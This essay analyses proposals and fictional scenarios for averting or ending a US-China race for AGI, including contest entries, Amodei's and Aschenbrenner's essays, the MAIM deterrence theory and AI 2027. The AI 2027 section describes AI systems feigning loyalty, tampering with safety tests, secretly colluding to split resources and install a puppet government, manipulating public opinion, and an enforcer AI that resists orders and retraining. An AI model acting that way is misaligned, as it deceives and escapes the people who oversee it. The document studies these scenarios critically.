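*A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) covers the Taiwan battle in two sentences, one reporting that it happens and the other that the nations of the world commit themselves more seriously to avoiding another. Wood doesn't say who won or who governs Taiwan afterwards, which both the United States and China would want to know before signing any agreement. A scare can also push rivals towards either restraint or an arms build-up. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to a hotline and a partial ban on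 nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union also went on to build far more missiles.

To detect cheating, Wood's leaders set up "global AI monitoring", in which independent AI systems with narrow abilities watch for work on weapons of mass destruction. He says they took inspiration from the monitoring of chemical and biological weapons, though the biological weapons treaty, unlike the chemical one, has never had inspectors. Wood adds that the monitoring would not give an improper advantage to anyone with access to its data. Coe and Vaynman found that inspections often fail to meet this condition. Wood credits cryptographic ideas from the blockchain debates of the 2020s with meeting it.

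A club of democracies imposes and enforces a set of safety rules called the Singularity Principles, which Wood himself had proposed in a book. The club grows from 16 members in 2023 to 40 in 2030 and 90 in 2034. If any group inside or outside the club tries to get around the rules, strict economic sanctions shut the group down.

Sanctions might well stop a company or a small country. China is the difficult case because, in Wood's account, it remained wary of multi-party politics until the mid-2030s. He doesn't say in his answers whether China had joined the club by 2034, or what the members would have done if it had rejected their rules.

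The problem then goes away because China becomes a democracy. The share of the world's people living in full democracies rises from 9.2% in 2027 to 35.7% in 2032 and 100% in 2041. Wood attributes China's change to AI, which calmed its leaders' fear of disorderly elections by checking facts and improving public debate online. That removes one objection to democracy but doesn't address the ruling party's interest in staying in power. Bellamy ended rivalry in much the same way, by having every advanced country adopt the same system.

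The two countries' AI systems also merge. Developers program each AI not to seize another's resources, and the systems start trading services. By the 2040s people no longer distinguish the American "Alphabet AGI" from the Chinese "Tencent AGI". The merger would remove the commitment problem, but it makes the technology common property without either government choosing this.

In Wood's scenario, the public distrusts the surveillance at first but accepts it after demonstrations that the software is trustworthy. By 2038, only 0.1% of people oppose AGI.

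### One AI for every government

Seven researchers at the University of Cambridge created *Core Central*, one of two entries to win second prize. Among other things, they had to explain how the world avoided a "race to the precipice", a phrase from *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (CSER, 2022), a notice from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Three of the seven discussed their world on *Imagine A World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about eight of the entries.

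The AGI has a central system, Core Central, and many semi-independent parts that look after particular regions or tasks, such as health and education. Governments that use it to help make decisions do better than their neighbours, so the neighbours adopt it too. By 2043 every government uses it. John Burden, a co-author, told the Future of Life Institute that a leader would find it very hard to turn down an obvious improvement in people's standard of living.

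This gives each country its own reason to join, and rivals don't have to strike a bargain with each other. The argument is most convincing for a small country. The American or Chinese government would also want to know who built the system, who could alter it, and whether it might favour the other side. Burden answers that the AI tries to make choices that are fair to all the countries using it. A suspicious government would need a way to check this before it let the system into its ministries.

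Burden expects dictators to lose out and acknowledges that countries used to power may drop in rank. He says he is still unsure how he feels about the disparity in power between countries that have the system and those that don't. A nuclear-armed country that stayed out would, like Fearon's declining state, have a motive to act early.

The Preservation and Alignment Organization, made up of about 10,000 people and parts of the AI, watches for components that stop doing what people intend. Burden thinks Core Central would cut out a rogue component like a cancer. These safeguards apply to the AI, but in the interview neither Burden nor his co-author Henry Shevlin describes what would happen to a country that disconnected from it.

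He also argues that two AGIs would be dangerous, because even a slight difference between their aims could lead to a struggle with humanity caught in the middle. If so, rivals have a strong reason to want a single system, but each would still prefer to build it itself.

Some people in this world still campaign for independent local AIs. Burden calls this a problem for further down the road, because "you can't make everyone happy all of the time". The whole world is due to vote on merging into a single state. Burden says the vote has not taken place when the timeline ends, although the podcast's host describes humanity as already united under one government. The timeline therefore complies with Aguirre's rule against a world government in 2045.

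### A quarantined AGI and a hollow state

*Hall of Mirrors*, by Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith, won a third prize. It contains no settlement between the powers. DeepMind has the world's only AGI, called Siren, and keeps it under such strict quarantine that the company even monitors people who have listened to Siren's music. The rest of the world uses lesser AI systems that do most measurable tasks nearly as well as leading experts.

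The American state has withered. The dollar collapses in the 2030s, and the only American organisations that can still coordinate on a large scale are Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart. China remains united, and its factories can make almost everything the world needs.

China has gained enormously on the United States, while a Western company holds a technology that could overturn China's advantage. Either fact could lead to war. Vassar explains the calm by saying that hardly anyone else tries to build AGI, because research is expensive and politically toxic and most people can't tell AGI from the tools they already use. The public may miss the difference, but it is hard to believe that the Chinese government would, since Vassar describes it as the one state that still works well.

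The powers have made each other no promises, so there is nothing to verify or enforce. Consent also plays little part, because most people live in separate media bubbles and no longer agree on what is real.

Vassar told the Future of Life Institute that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in his story and for people to handle it carefully enough to survive. He gave his imagined system a more than 70% chance of falling apart well before 2045. He had also assumed several pieces of good luck, though he tried to avoid any with less than about a 10% chance. That limit still allows a very unlikely story, because three independent events with a 10% chance each would all happen only one time in a thousand.

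He wanted the short stories to hint at how unstable this world was. So the judges rewarded an entry that expressed doubts about the peace, as long as the peace lasted until 2045.

### A false alarm and an accord

Jackson Wagner's prizewinning entry best explains why the United States and China might reach an agreement. In the plot, as Wagner summarises it in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, governments learn to make wiser decisions, the reforms spread because countries compete for economic growth, and the better-run world then recognises the danger of AI and works together to deal with it.

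The scenario starts in 2024, when China encourages local governments to automate their paperwork. Some provinces go further and combine AI with prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The results are good, and other countries copy the approach. But armed forces also rush to adopt AI, and in 2038 this nearly causes a war.

American and Chinese military AI systems on opposite sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending more aggressive deployments, and each side reacts to the other's moves. For about a day both countries wrongly believe they are being invaded, until high-level talks end what becomes known as the Flash Crash War.

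Two years later the powers adopt the Delhi Accords. They merge all the leading AI projects into one international programme, control the supply of chips and suppress advanced research elsewhere.

The entry gives two reasons for this besides the scare. Both powers want to avoid extinction, and the distant future looks so strange that neither can say what winning would mean. Wagner compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people choose fair rules when they don't know what position they will hold. The comparison works only if neither government thinks it is ahead, because a country with a two-year lead knows quite a lot about its position.

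The merger itself is a more promising idea. Two countries that work in the same programme advance together, so neither has to trust the other's promise to share the benefits later. The danger returns if one of them leaves with what it has learned. Chip controls would restrain a great power with its own factories less than they would restrain countries that depend on others for chips.

The entry addresses consent through domestic reforms. Americans still elect a Congress, which sets goals such as longer life expectancy, and most laws pass automatically if the markets forecast that they will help. Chinese provinces get more freedom to experiment. These reforms give no say to people in other countries whose research the Accords would suppress.

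The agreement depends on governments having already become much wiser. In a comment under the contest announcement, Wagner admitted that this was the main way he was "playing on easy mode". He had made the reforms look effortless and inevitable, when he considered them achievable but a long shot.

Mako Yass won the top prize for *To Light*. The Future of Life Institute describes his central idea as a set of tests that could reveal an AI system's true intentions before its release. Such tests would also be useful to inspectors if both sides trusted the results.

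### The argument over the rules

The institute announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, and several readers there objected to the rules. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI and more concentrated power by the fifth year, so he thought no story could follow the rules and still be plausible.

A commenter called Czynski urged entrants to break the rules. He argued that a plausible world would have to violate those about the balance of power, the rising regions and the absence of war, because all three required geopolitics to look much as it does today. He said that promoting such a picture amounted to lying to the public, and that the institute might also deceive itself and choose its priorities badly.

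One of the organisers replied that a very fast transition was not guaranteed. At the time, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about a 20% chance that it would take more than 60 months. He said they had kept the rest of the world familiar in the spirit of "varying one thing at a time", and were not claiming that this was the most probable future. The contest was a first step, and the institute hoped to try other starting conditions later.

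Another commenter, who had no connection with the institute, defended the rules. He argued that people often describe an unlikely goal in detail to help them work towards it, as the founders of a rocket company might with a plan to settle Mars. In his view, the institute had picked a goal that most people, including people in China, could welcome, and the entrants' job was to find out whether any plausible route led there. He accepted that a story with a 0.001% chance of coming true could mislead readers about the odds.

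Assuming peace is reasonable for many purposes. It lets an author explore how AGI could change hospitals in a peaceful world, when otherwise every entry would have to be about war. But varying one thing at a time works only if the things held fixed don't depend on the thing that varies, and the balance of power may depend heavily on AI. An author who adds AGI and keeps the balance of power steady has assumed an answer to one of the biggest questions about AGI.

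Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, suggested a way to tell good optimism from bad. He imagined asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID. They would write about a milder virus and more effective masks, and policies based on those stories would fail. He thought contestants should be free to propose actions that were very hard to carry out, but should not make the background facts more convenient than they were. He wanted the judges to mark down entries that did, and an organiser said the team would consider changing the rules to emphasise the point.

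By this standard, Wagner's merger of AI projects is a fair proposal because governments could choose it. They are lucky, though, to complete it a few years before anyone discovers how to build a truly superhuman AI. Vassar's world depends much more on luck, because its peace lasts only while other governments fail to pursue AGI.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that a scenario might satisfy the equilibrium rule even if an AGI held all the real power and delegated decisions to Washington, Brussels and Beijing because people would like those capitals to keep mattering. The rule's defender told him that this was exactly the kind of work the institute was looking for. The finalists took similar liberties. Wagner mentions a Kenyan team that replaced today's political divisions with "digital nations".

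The method has produced at least one practical idea. In 2019 the institute ran a worldbuilding meeting for 40 or 50 people under similar ground rules. Participants came up with the idea of AI assistants that have a duty to act in their user's interest, as a lawyer does for a client. Aguirre said in the Future of Life Institute podcast that the idea had led to two published papers, and he doubted the organisers would have thought of it otherwise. The institute hoped the answers about arms races would suggest policies in the same way. One country can require loyal AI assistants by itself, but global monitoring and a merged AI programme need the United States and China to act together.

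## Peace through one side's victory

A merged AI programme needs two willing governments. Some scenarios avoid that requirement because one side gets so far ahead in AI that the other's best option is to accept its terms. Two widely read essays from 2024 describe versions of this outcome, both with the United States and its allies as the winners.

### Two routes from a lead to a peace

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Most of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is about what AI could do for health, poverty and work. In the part on peace and government, he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, so people who want that result will have to bring it about. He proposes an "entente" of democracies, an idea he credits to a draft from the research institute RAND. It would work in five steps:

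1. The democracies secure their supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their rivals.
2. They use AI to gain clear military superiority.
3. They offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries, in return for support in promoting democracy.
4. As countries join, the most hostile governments become isolated.
5. Those governments decide that they would do better to take the same offer and stop competing.

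The lead might be temporary, but Amodei hopes that democracies could make it last. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* states more bluntly that authoritarian countries can either become liberal democracies and share in the wealth or face a superior military equipped with AI.

Amodei explains the fifth step the least, although it needs the most explanation. China might gain a great deal from the bargain, but its ruling party would decide whether to accept it, and accepting would mean supporting the spread of a system that could remove the party from power. Amodei also doesn't describe what a nuclear-armed government would do as it became more isolated, or how it could be sure that it would keep receiving the benefits after it stopped competing.

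Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the losing side better terms in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects AI to automate AI research, which would turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming military advantage. He therefore wants the United States to build enormous datacentres, protect its laboratories from spies and eventually run the work as a government project. He rejects a treaty between equals because either side could break out of it too quickly. But once it is clear that America will win, he would offer China a deal in which Washington would promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

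Under this deal the Communist Party stays in power, so Beijing has a much stronger reason to sign than it would under Amodei's. But nothing would hold Washington to its promises once it had won, which is the commitment problem again. The timing is also dangerous, since China would receive the offer when it knew it was losing but could still do something about it. Aschenbrenner recognises this and presents the deal partly as a way to head off a last-minute attack, though it can do that only if China believes the promise.

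### From winning to staying ahead

Anthropic's more recent plans are less ambitious. In *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, the company wants the United States and its allies to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It warns that calling the competition a race falsely implies a finish line, and expects the contest to continue.

The argument that such a lead is possible rests on compute. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries and using distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If governments closed these routes, the gap in computing power would become a gap in AI ability. That gap could then widen by itself, because better AI systems speed up the research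 that produces the next ones.

In the paper's favourable scenario, China can't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The lead attracts allies, who enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules. The United States then has "significant leverage" to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. The scenario ends there, and Anthropic doesn't say what Beijing agrees to or why leverage would make it cooperate rather than try harder to catch up. The company expects the contest to go on, so it isn't claiming to describe a peace, but its scenario still depends on China tolerating a growing disadvantage for years.

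When Anthropic wrote, the American lead was much smaller than the company's target. In written answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) estimated that R1, a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, had temporarily cut the lead from 18 months to 6. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead at six or seven months, so Anthropic's target is roughly two to four times as large.

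The size of the lead became more important in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. Its reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei's plan begins with independent evaluators working inside each company, followed by common limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

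Amodei would let the democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks widening the lead over three to five years could allow later negotiations with China. The talks would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons, and might progress to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He considers a complete global pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

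The timelines in this plan are hard to reconcile. Amodei says that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but a lead of six or seven months would allow only about half a year of it. He also fears that a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, much sooner than the negotiations he hopes for.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes a similar objection on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and resume competing only if negotiations failed.

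ChinaTalk disagrees that a slowdown would quickly use up the American lead. Chinese developers learn a lot by following American ones, and ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, their followers would have less to copy and would slow down too. On this view, the United States could regulate AI without a settlement of any kind, at least for a while.

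Amodei's position on China had changed little by the end of the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports coordination with Beijing on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He adds that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

### Whether the side behind gives in

All these plans assume that a country that falls far enough behind will become more willing to accept its rival's terms. The early nuclear age is a good test of this, because only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. China was even further behind the superpowers in the early 1960s, and it also built a bomb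 instead of asking for terms.

The two superpowers eventually limited their long-range missiles through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Falcucci's *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* points out that Amodei mentions these talks in his September essay. But they produced an agreement in 1972, when the Soviet Union already had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. This suggests that rivals accept limits once neither expects to get ahead, which is nearly the opposite of what the entente assumes.

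The events of 1991 give the strategy some support. The Soviet Union had fallen far behind economically, and its leaders stopped competing. But the country broke up largely because of crises at home, and Russia kept its nuclear weapons. Russia's quarrel with the West returned within a generation, so 1991 is a poor precedent for a permanent settlement.

China's response to American chip controls, which began in October 2022, is more direct evidence. By Anthropic's own account, Beijing has spent enormous sums on its chip industry, and Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. China has reacted to being behind by trying to catch up. Anthropic believes the controls have not hurt enough yet. That may be true, but it would mean that nobody has seen the effect the strategy relies on.

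Chinese state media also interpreted Amodei's call for a slowdown as part of the competition. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily described the call as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance" and compared the proposed coordination to a club that writes its rules before inviting the guests. China Daily also said that the two countries should cooperate on dangers that neither can manage alone, and welcomed their planned dialogue on AI safety. The governments agreed to this dialogue while the American lead was still short, so talks can begin without a commanding lead.

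A large lead might provoke a war. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that a lead Washington sees as a cushion "could look like a closing window" to Beijing. He cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it succeeded. A critic quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* complains more generally that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and set off an arms race.

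The earlier steps of the entente are more believable. A small or medium-sized country that needs AI has good reason to join whichever group offers the best systems, and gives up little by joining. The coalition could therefore recruit most of the world and still face a hostile China at the end.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the country behind in the race to superintelligence would fight back before the leader could finish building it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They were responding to a congressional advisory commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence before China does.

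*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country behind in the AI race would lose whether or not the leader kept control of its AI. An AI out of control would endanger everyone, while a leader in control could dictate terms to everyone else. The rival would therefore try to stop the project, starting with spying and covert interference and, if those failed, moving on to open cyberattacks or even strikes on datacentres. Since each power knows that the other can do this, neither dares to make an outright bid for dominance. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

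They claim that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers and doesn't depend on a long treaty negotiation. They still list several conditions for keeping it stable:

- Each side can see what the other is building, by spying at first and later through agreed inspections.
- Datacentres stay vulnerable. The powers agree not to fortify them, much as the treaty of 1972 limited missile defences.
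- Both understand in advance which actions would bring which response, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.
- They can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.
- Large datacentres are far from cities, and smugglers can't supply chips to extremists or reckless governments.

The result would be a stalemate that delayed superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't want it to last for decades. They expect the fear of sabotage to make governments more willing to accept inspections, which could lead to something better.

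This is a persuasive argument against the victory plans. A government that believed its survival was at stake would surely consider sabotage, and both the United States and China have capable spies and hackers. It's much less clear that the threat of sabotage would produce a stable peace.

One difficulty is knowing when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research advances gradually and is hard to tell from ordinary business. A government might act too late if it waited for proof, or attack a harmless business if it didn't. Inspections would help, but they'd also show the inspectors what to attack, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control generally. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could report only whether a site was following the rules, though they admit this is speculative.

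The punishment is also much milder than nuclear retaliation. A country that starts a nuclear war can expect to lose its cities, but one that secretly races towards superintelligence might lose a few months' work and some equipment, then try again. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. Iran repaired the damage and went on enriching uranium. Sabotage can delay a rival, but the attacker has to keep repeating it, and each attack gives the victim a reason to retaliate.

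Governments have also been more patient with dangerous rivals than the theory predicts. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A threat is a weak deterrent if leaders might be too cautious to carry it out, especially against a country that could respond with nuclear weapons.

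The balance may not last, either. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security flaws in one month than they did in all of 2025. If the leading country can use AI to secure its networks, its rival will be less able to interfere through cyberattacks as the lead grows, which gives the rival another reason to strike early.

MAIM also needs more diplomacy than "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests. The paper dismisses a moratorium on AI development partly because nobody could verify it, but MAIM itself requires governments to recognise dangerous projects, agree not to fortify datacentres and share an understanding of how each would respond to an attack. Much of this would have to go into a treaty. MAIM's threat of force does provide a penalty for cheating, which a plain moratorium lacks.

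### How much of the race is a story

Both the victory plans and the sabotage theory assume that the United States and China are racing towards the same prize. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of merely talking about one. They warned that such talk could discourage careful thought and push governments into a race that hadn't yet begun. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the belief in a race for decisive advantage is false but could be self-fulfilling.

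Transformer describes how this belief has helped the companies that promote it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a campaign paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan mentioned China more than thirty times and tied every request to the rivalry.

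Proponents of the victory and deterrence plans have interests too. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and datacentres. Wang's company, Scale AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022 while he was warning Congress about China. In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", about two months before he and his co-authors published their case against trying to win outright. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict.

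The story of a race between America and China can support opposite policies. Anthropic says that America stays ahead by withholding chips from China, whereas Nvidia, which sells chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. This suggests that each company describes the race in a way that supports the policy it already prefers, though it doesn't show that either is wrong about China.

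Transformer's account draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support for his view. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic and paid for some of the research institutes that shaped American policy.

There is good evidence that the United States and China are competing over AI. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. According to Anthropic, China's armed forces are already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want to build AGI. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Reuters report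 in which President Trump opposed slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins".

The evidence for a race to a decisive prize is much weaker. China's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and its government hasn't pooled the country's compute in one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require. The supposed deadline has also moved. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected the transformation in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's paper of May 2026 puts it in 2028. The delay weakens the claim that the next two years will decide everything, though it doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

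If Beijing sees AI mainly as a tool for its economy and armed forces, it has no reason to concede defeat when an American company announces AGI. It might not even try to stop the project, since it wouldn't think everything depended on AGI. American policy could change that view. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens by saying the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

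## A treaty made by machines: AI 2027

Under the plans for an American victory, China would have to rely on promises that Washington could break once it had won. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, two AI systems avoid this problem by building a third AI to enforce the promises, after the two governments fail to reach an agreement themselves.

Kokotajlo and colleagues follow two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and the President responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent. By August, AI systems do most AI research. The United States has 70% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%. China makes overtures about arms control, but American officials would rather increase their lead.

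In September 2027 researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the press in October, and the story then splits into two endings. A committee of executives and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down in one and 6–4 to carry on in the other. Both endings include a treaty built around an AI called Consensus-1.

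### Why the diplomats fail

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and starts again with a less capable system whose reasoning people can read. This uses up its lead over DeepCent. To protect OpenBrain, the President gets the five American companies trailing it to close their AGI projects and sell it most of their compute. OpenBrain now has half of the world's AI compute, five times as much as DeepCent. China's leaders fear they will never catch up, and they consider going to war if they can't get both countries to slow down.

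In December 2027 diplomats discuss five options:

- do nothing
- go to war
- pause AI development
- merge the two countries' research into one international project
- create an international regulator for AI, like the agency that inspects nuclear sites.

The two governments do not make a deal. Both countries have been working on technology to enforce one, but neither government is convinced that the technology would guarantee the other's honesty, and neither wants to look as if it is giving in.

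In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each way to verify a deal. A complete shutdown of all chips would be the easiest to check, but both countries would lose the use of their chips and would suspect each other of hiding some. A hidden cluster with 5% of the original compute could do research at roughly 5% of the original speed, so in the long run a shutdown would favour the country that was better at hiding chips. Monitoring devices on the chips look more promising, if each side lets the other help design and install them. Advanced AI might also produce a working lie detector, but politicians don't want one.

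Distrust and pride are believable reasons for the talks to fail, but AI 2027 does not explain why China then stays at peace. China's position resembles that of Fearon's declining state, its leaders have been considering war, and the only American response is to tighten export controls and put location trackers on chips.

### The bargain between the AIs

By February 2028 the President is taking advice from an OpenBrain system called Safer-3, which sets out three strategies: hold back and let China overtake, race to overpower China, or make a deal. He chooses to race. He thinks that if China does go to war, the two sides can probably reach a deal before the war turns nuclear.

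The two countries hold a summit in June. Some of the American delegates wear earpieces connected to Safer-4, a superintelligence, while the Chinese delegates have laptops connected to their own system, DeepCent-2. Safer-4 suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be loyal. The Americans offer to prove this if China hands over the model's weights, but China suspects a trick. The Americans then offer a set of tests, which older Chinese models build and run. DeepCent-2 passes, but since it effectively controls security in China's datacentres, it could have tampered with the results.

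In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4, perhaps through hints in its public writing that only another superintelligence would understand. It admits that it cares nothing for China and wants resources for its own research. The two systems divide up the resources of outer space. Safer-4 gets property rights to most of them because it and its American partners are stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. For a few per cent more, DeepCent-2 will let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government and install a puppet state.

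Neither system trusts the other, so they need a way to enforce the bargain. They write a decoy treaty for the public and agree to design Consensus-1, an AI whose first duty is to enforce the terms, even if someone later orders it or tries to retrain it to do otherwise. They will also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. The United States and China are to replace their old chips with the new ones under international monitoring. These measures will openly enforce the decoy treaty and secretly enforce the division of space.

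DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders only about the decoy. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, so the American government signs the treaty knowing it is a deception.

### Why breaking the treaty means a civil war

In theory, this arrangement solves the commitment problem. An ordinary treaty lasts only as long as each government prefers to keep it, which is why an American president could leave the Iran deal in 2018. Under the treaty in *AI 2027*, a president who wanted to attack China would first have to defeat the part of America's own machinery that Consensus-1 runs.

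Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a country that breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30% complete. It would be fighting 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its rival's. Hidden datacentres would matter less than under a normal treaty, because once most of a country's chips were new, those chips would be bound to find the hidden datacentres.

Each country's enforcer is already inside its borders, so the treaty doesn't rely on the victim or a world police force to punish a betrayal.

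The same feature would make mistakes very hard to correct. If both the Americans and the Chinese came to regret the terms, the AI would still put those terms above their orders. They would be safe only if the treaty contained a procedure for changing it, and the scenario doesn't mention one.

AI 2027 describes the treaty's enforcement in unusual detail for this kind of scenario, but it says almost nothing about the public terms except that they give both countries practically everything they want. Earlier in the story, both countries move forces towards Taiwan, whose factories make most of America's AI chips, and China prepares to invade. A treaty that satisfied both governments would have to deal with the island.

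### Changing the chips in step

The chip factories switch to the new design in August 2028. Each country upgrades gradually, on a schedule that lets both finish at about the same time, so that neither can gain by backing out. The new chips are still a minority in October, and the story does not describe when they become the majority.

Replacing chips at the same rate would restrain China sooner than the United States. Suppose that OpenBrain has 50 units of compute and DeepCent has 10, as in the scenario, and that compute alone decides who would win a fight. When each has replaced 30% of its chips, the United States still has 35 old units. If it broke the treaty, it would face its own 15 new units and China's 10, a total of 25. It would keep the advantage until 40% of the chips were new, whereas China would be outnumbered from the first day.

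Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that both sides could replace their most important chips first, which would give each side more to lose from an early betrayal. China could also demand that the United States start earlier or move faster, as a negotiator working for China probably would have.

### Who checks the designers and whom they serve

Monitors can count chips and perhaps confirm that they run only Consensus-1, but knowing what Consensus-1 will do is much harder. By April 2028 OpenBrain's own researchers can't keep up with Safer-4's work, and they disagree about whether it is loyal. AI systems wrote most of the tests it passed and most of the argument that it is safe.

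Each government could ask its own AI to check the design. That protects the Americans if Safer-4 is loyal, as it turns out to be in this ending, but it doesn't protect the Chinese, because DeepCent-2 has already betrayed them.

The treaty is therefore poor evidence that the United States and China could settle their rivalry with the help of AI. China's government accepts a document that its adviser knows to be false, and has no share in the real bargain. The outcome depends on America having a loyal superintelligence and China a disloyal one. AI 2027 attributes this difference to DeepCent's lack of expertise and its inability to slow down without falling further behind, which lead it to settle for a quick safety method that doesn't work. But if both systems had been loyal, they would have had to bargain over everything that divides their governments, and the scenario doesn't show how that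 would go.

Ordinary Americans don't know what they are agreeing to either. In May 2028 the administration releases a smaller version of Safer-4, secretly instructed to improve public opinion of AI. People in both countries greet the treaty with joy. The Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, leads by five points in September and wins the presidency in November. When voters ask him who controls the AI systems, he mentions a committee of experts and gives no details.

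### A coup and a world government

Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China. The Communist Party tries to suppress them, but its own AI systems sabotage the effort. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then elections. The superintelligences on both sides have been planning this for years.

Consensus-1 hasn't failed at this point. DeepCent-2 had agreed to the overthrow in the secret bargain, so Consensus-1 may be following terms that China's leaders never saw. The treaty leads to a delayed American victory, close to the result Amodei hoped for when he wrote of an "eternal 1991".

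Similar events take place in other countries, and conflicts elsewhere die down or end in America's favour. Countries then join a federal world government with United Nations branding "but obvious US control". AI 2027 covers the whole change in one short paragraph, as abruptly as anything in Stapledon. It doesn't explain what happens to China's nuclear weapons during the coup, or why Russia joins two years after hinting at "strategic countermeasures" against the AI powers.

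American control might also mean control by a small group of Americans. The AI systems answer to an Oversight Committee of ten to twenty people, roughly half technology executives and half government officials, including the President. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the committee must eventually either hand its power to democratic institutions or use AI to subvert them. They find both outcomes plausible. If it subverted them, the committee could probably keep its power indefinitely, perhaps while elections still looked normal.

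### A similar treaty before human extinction

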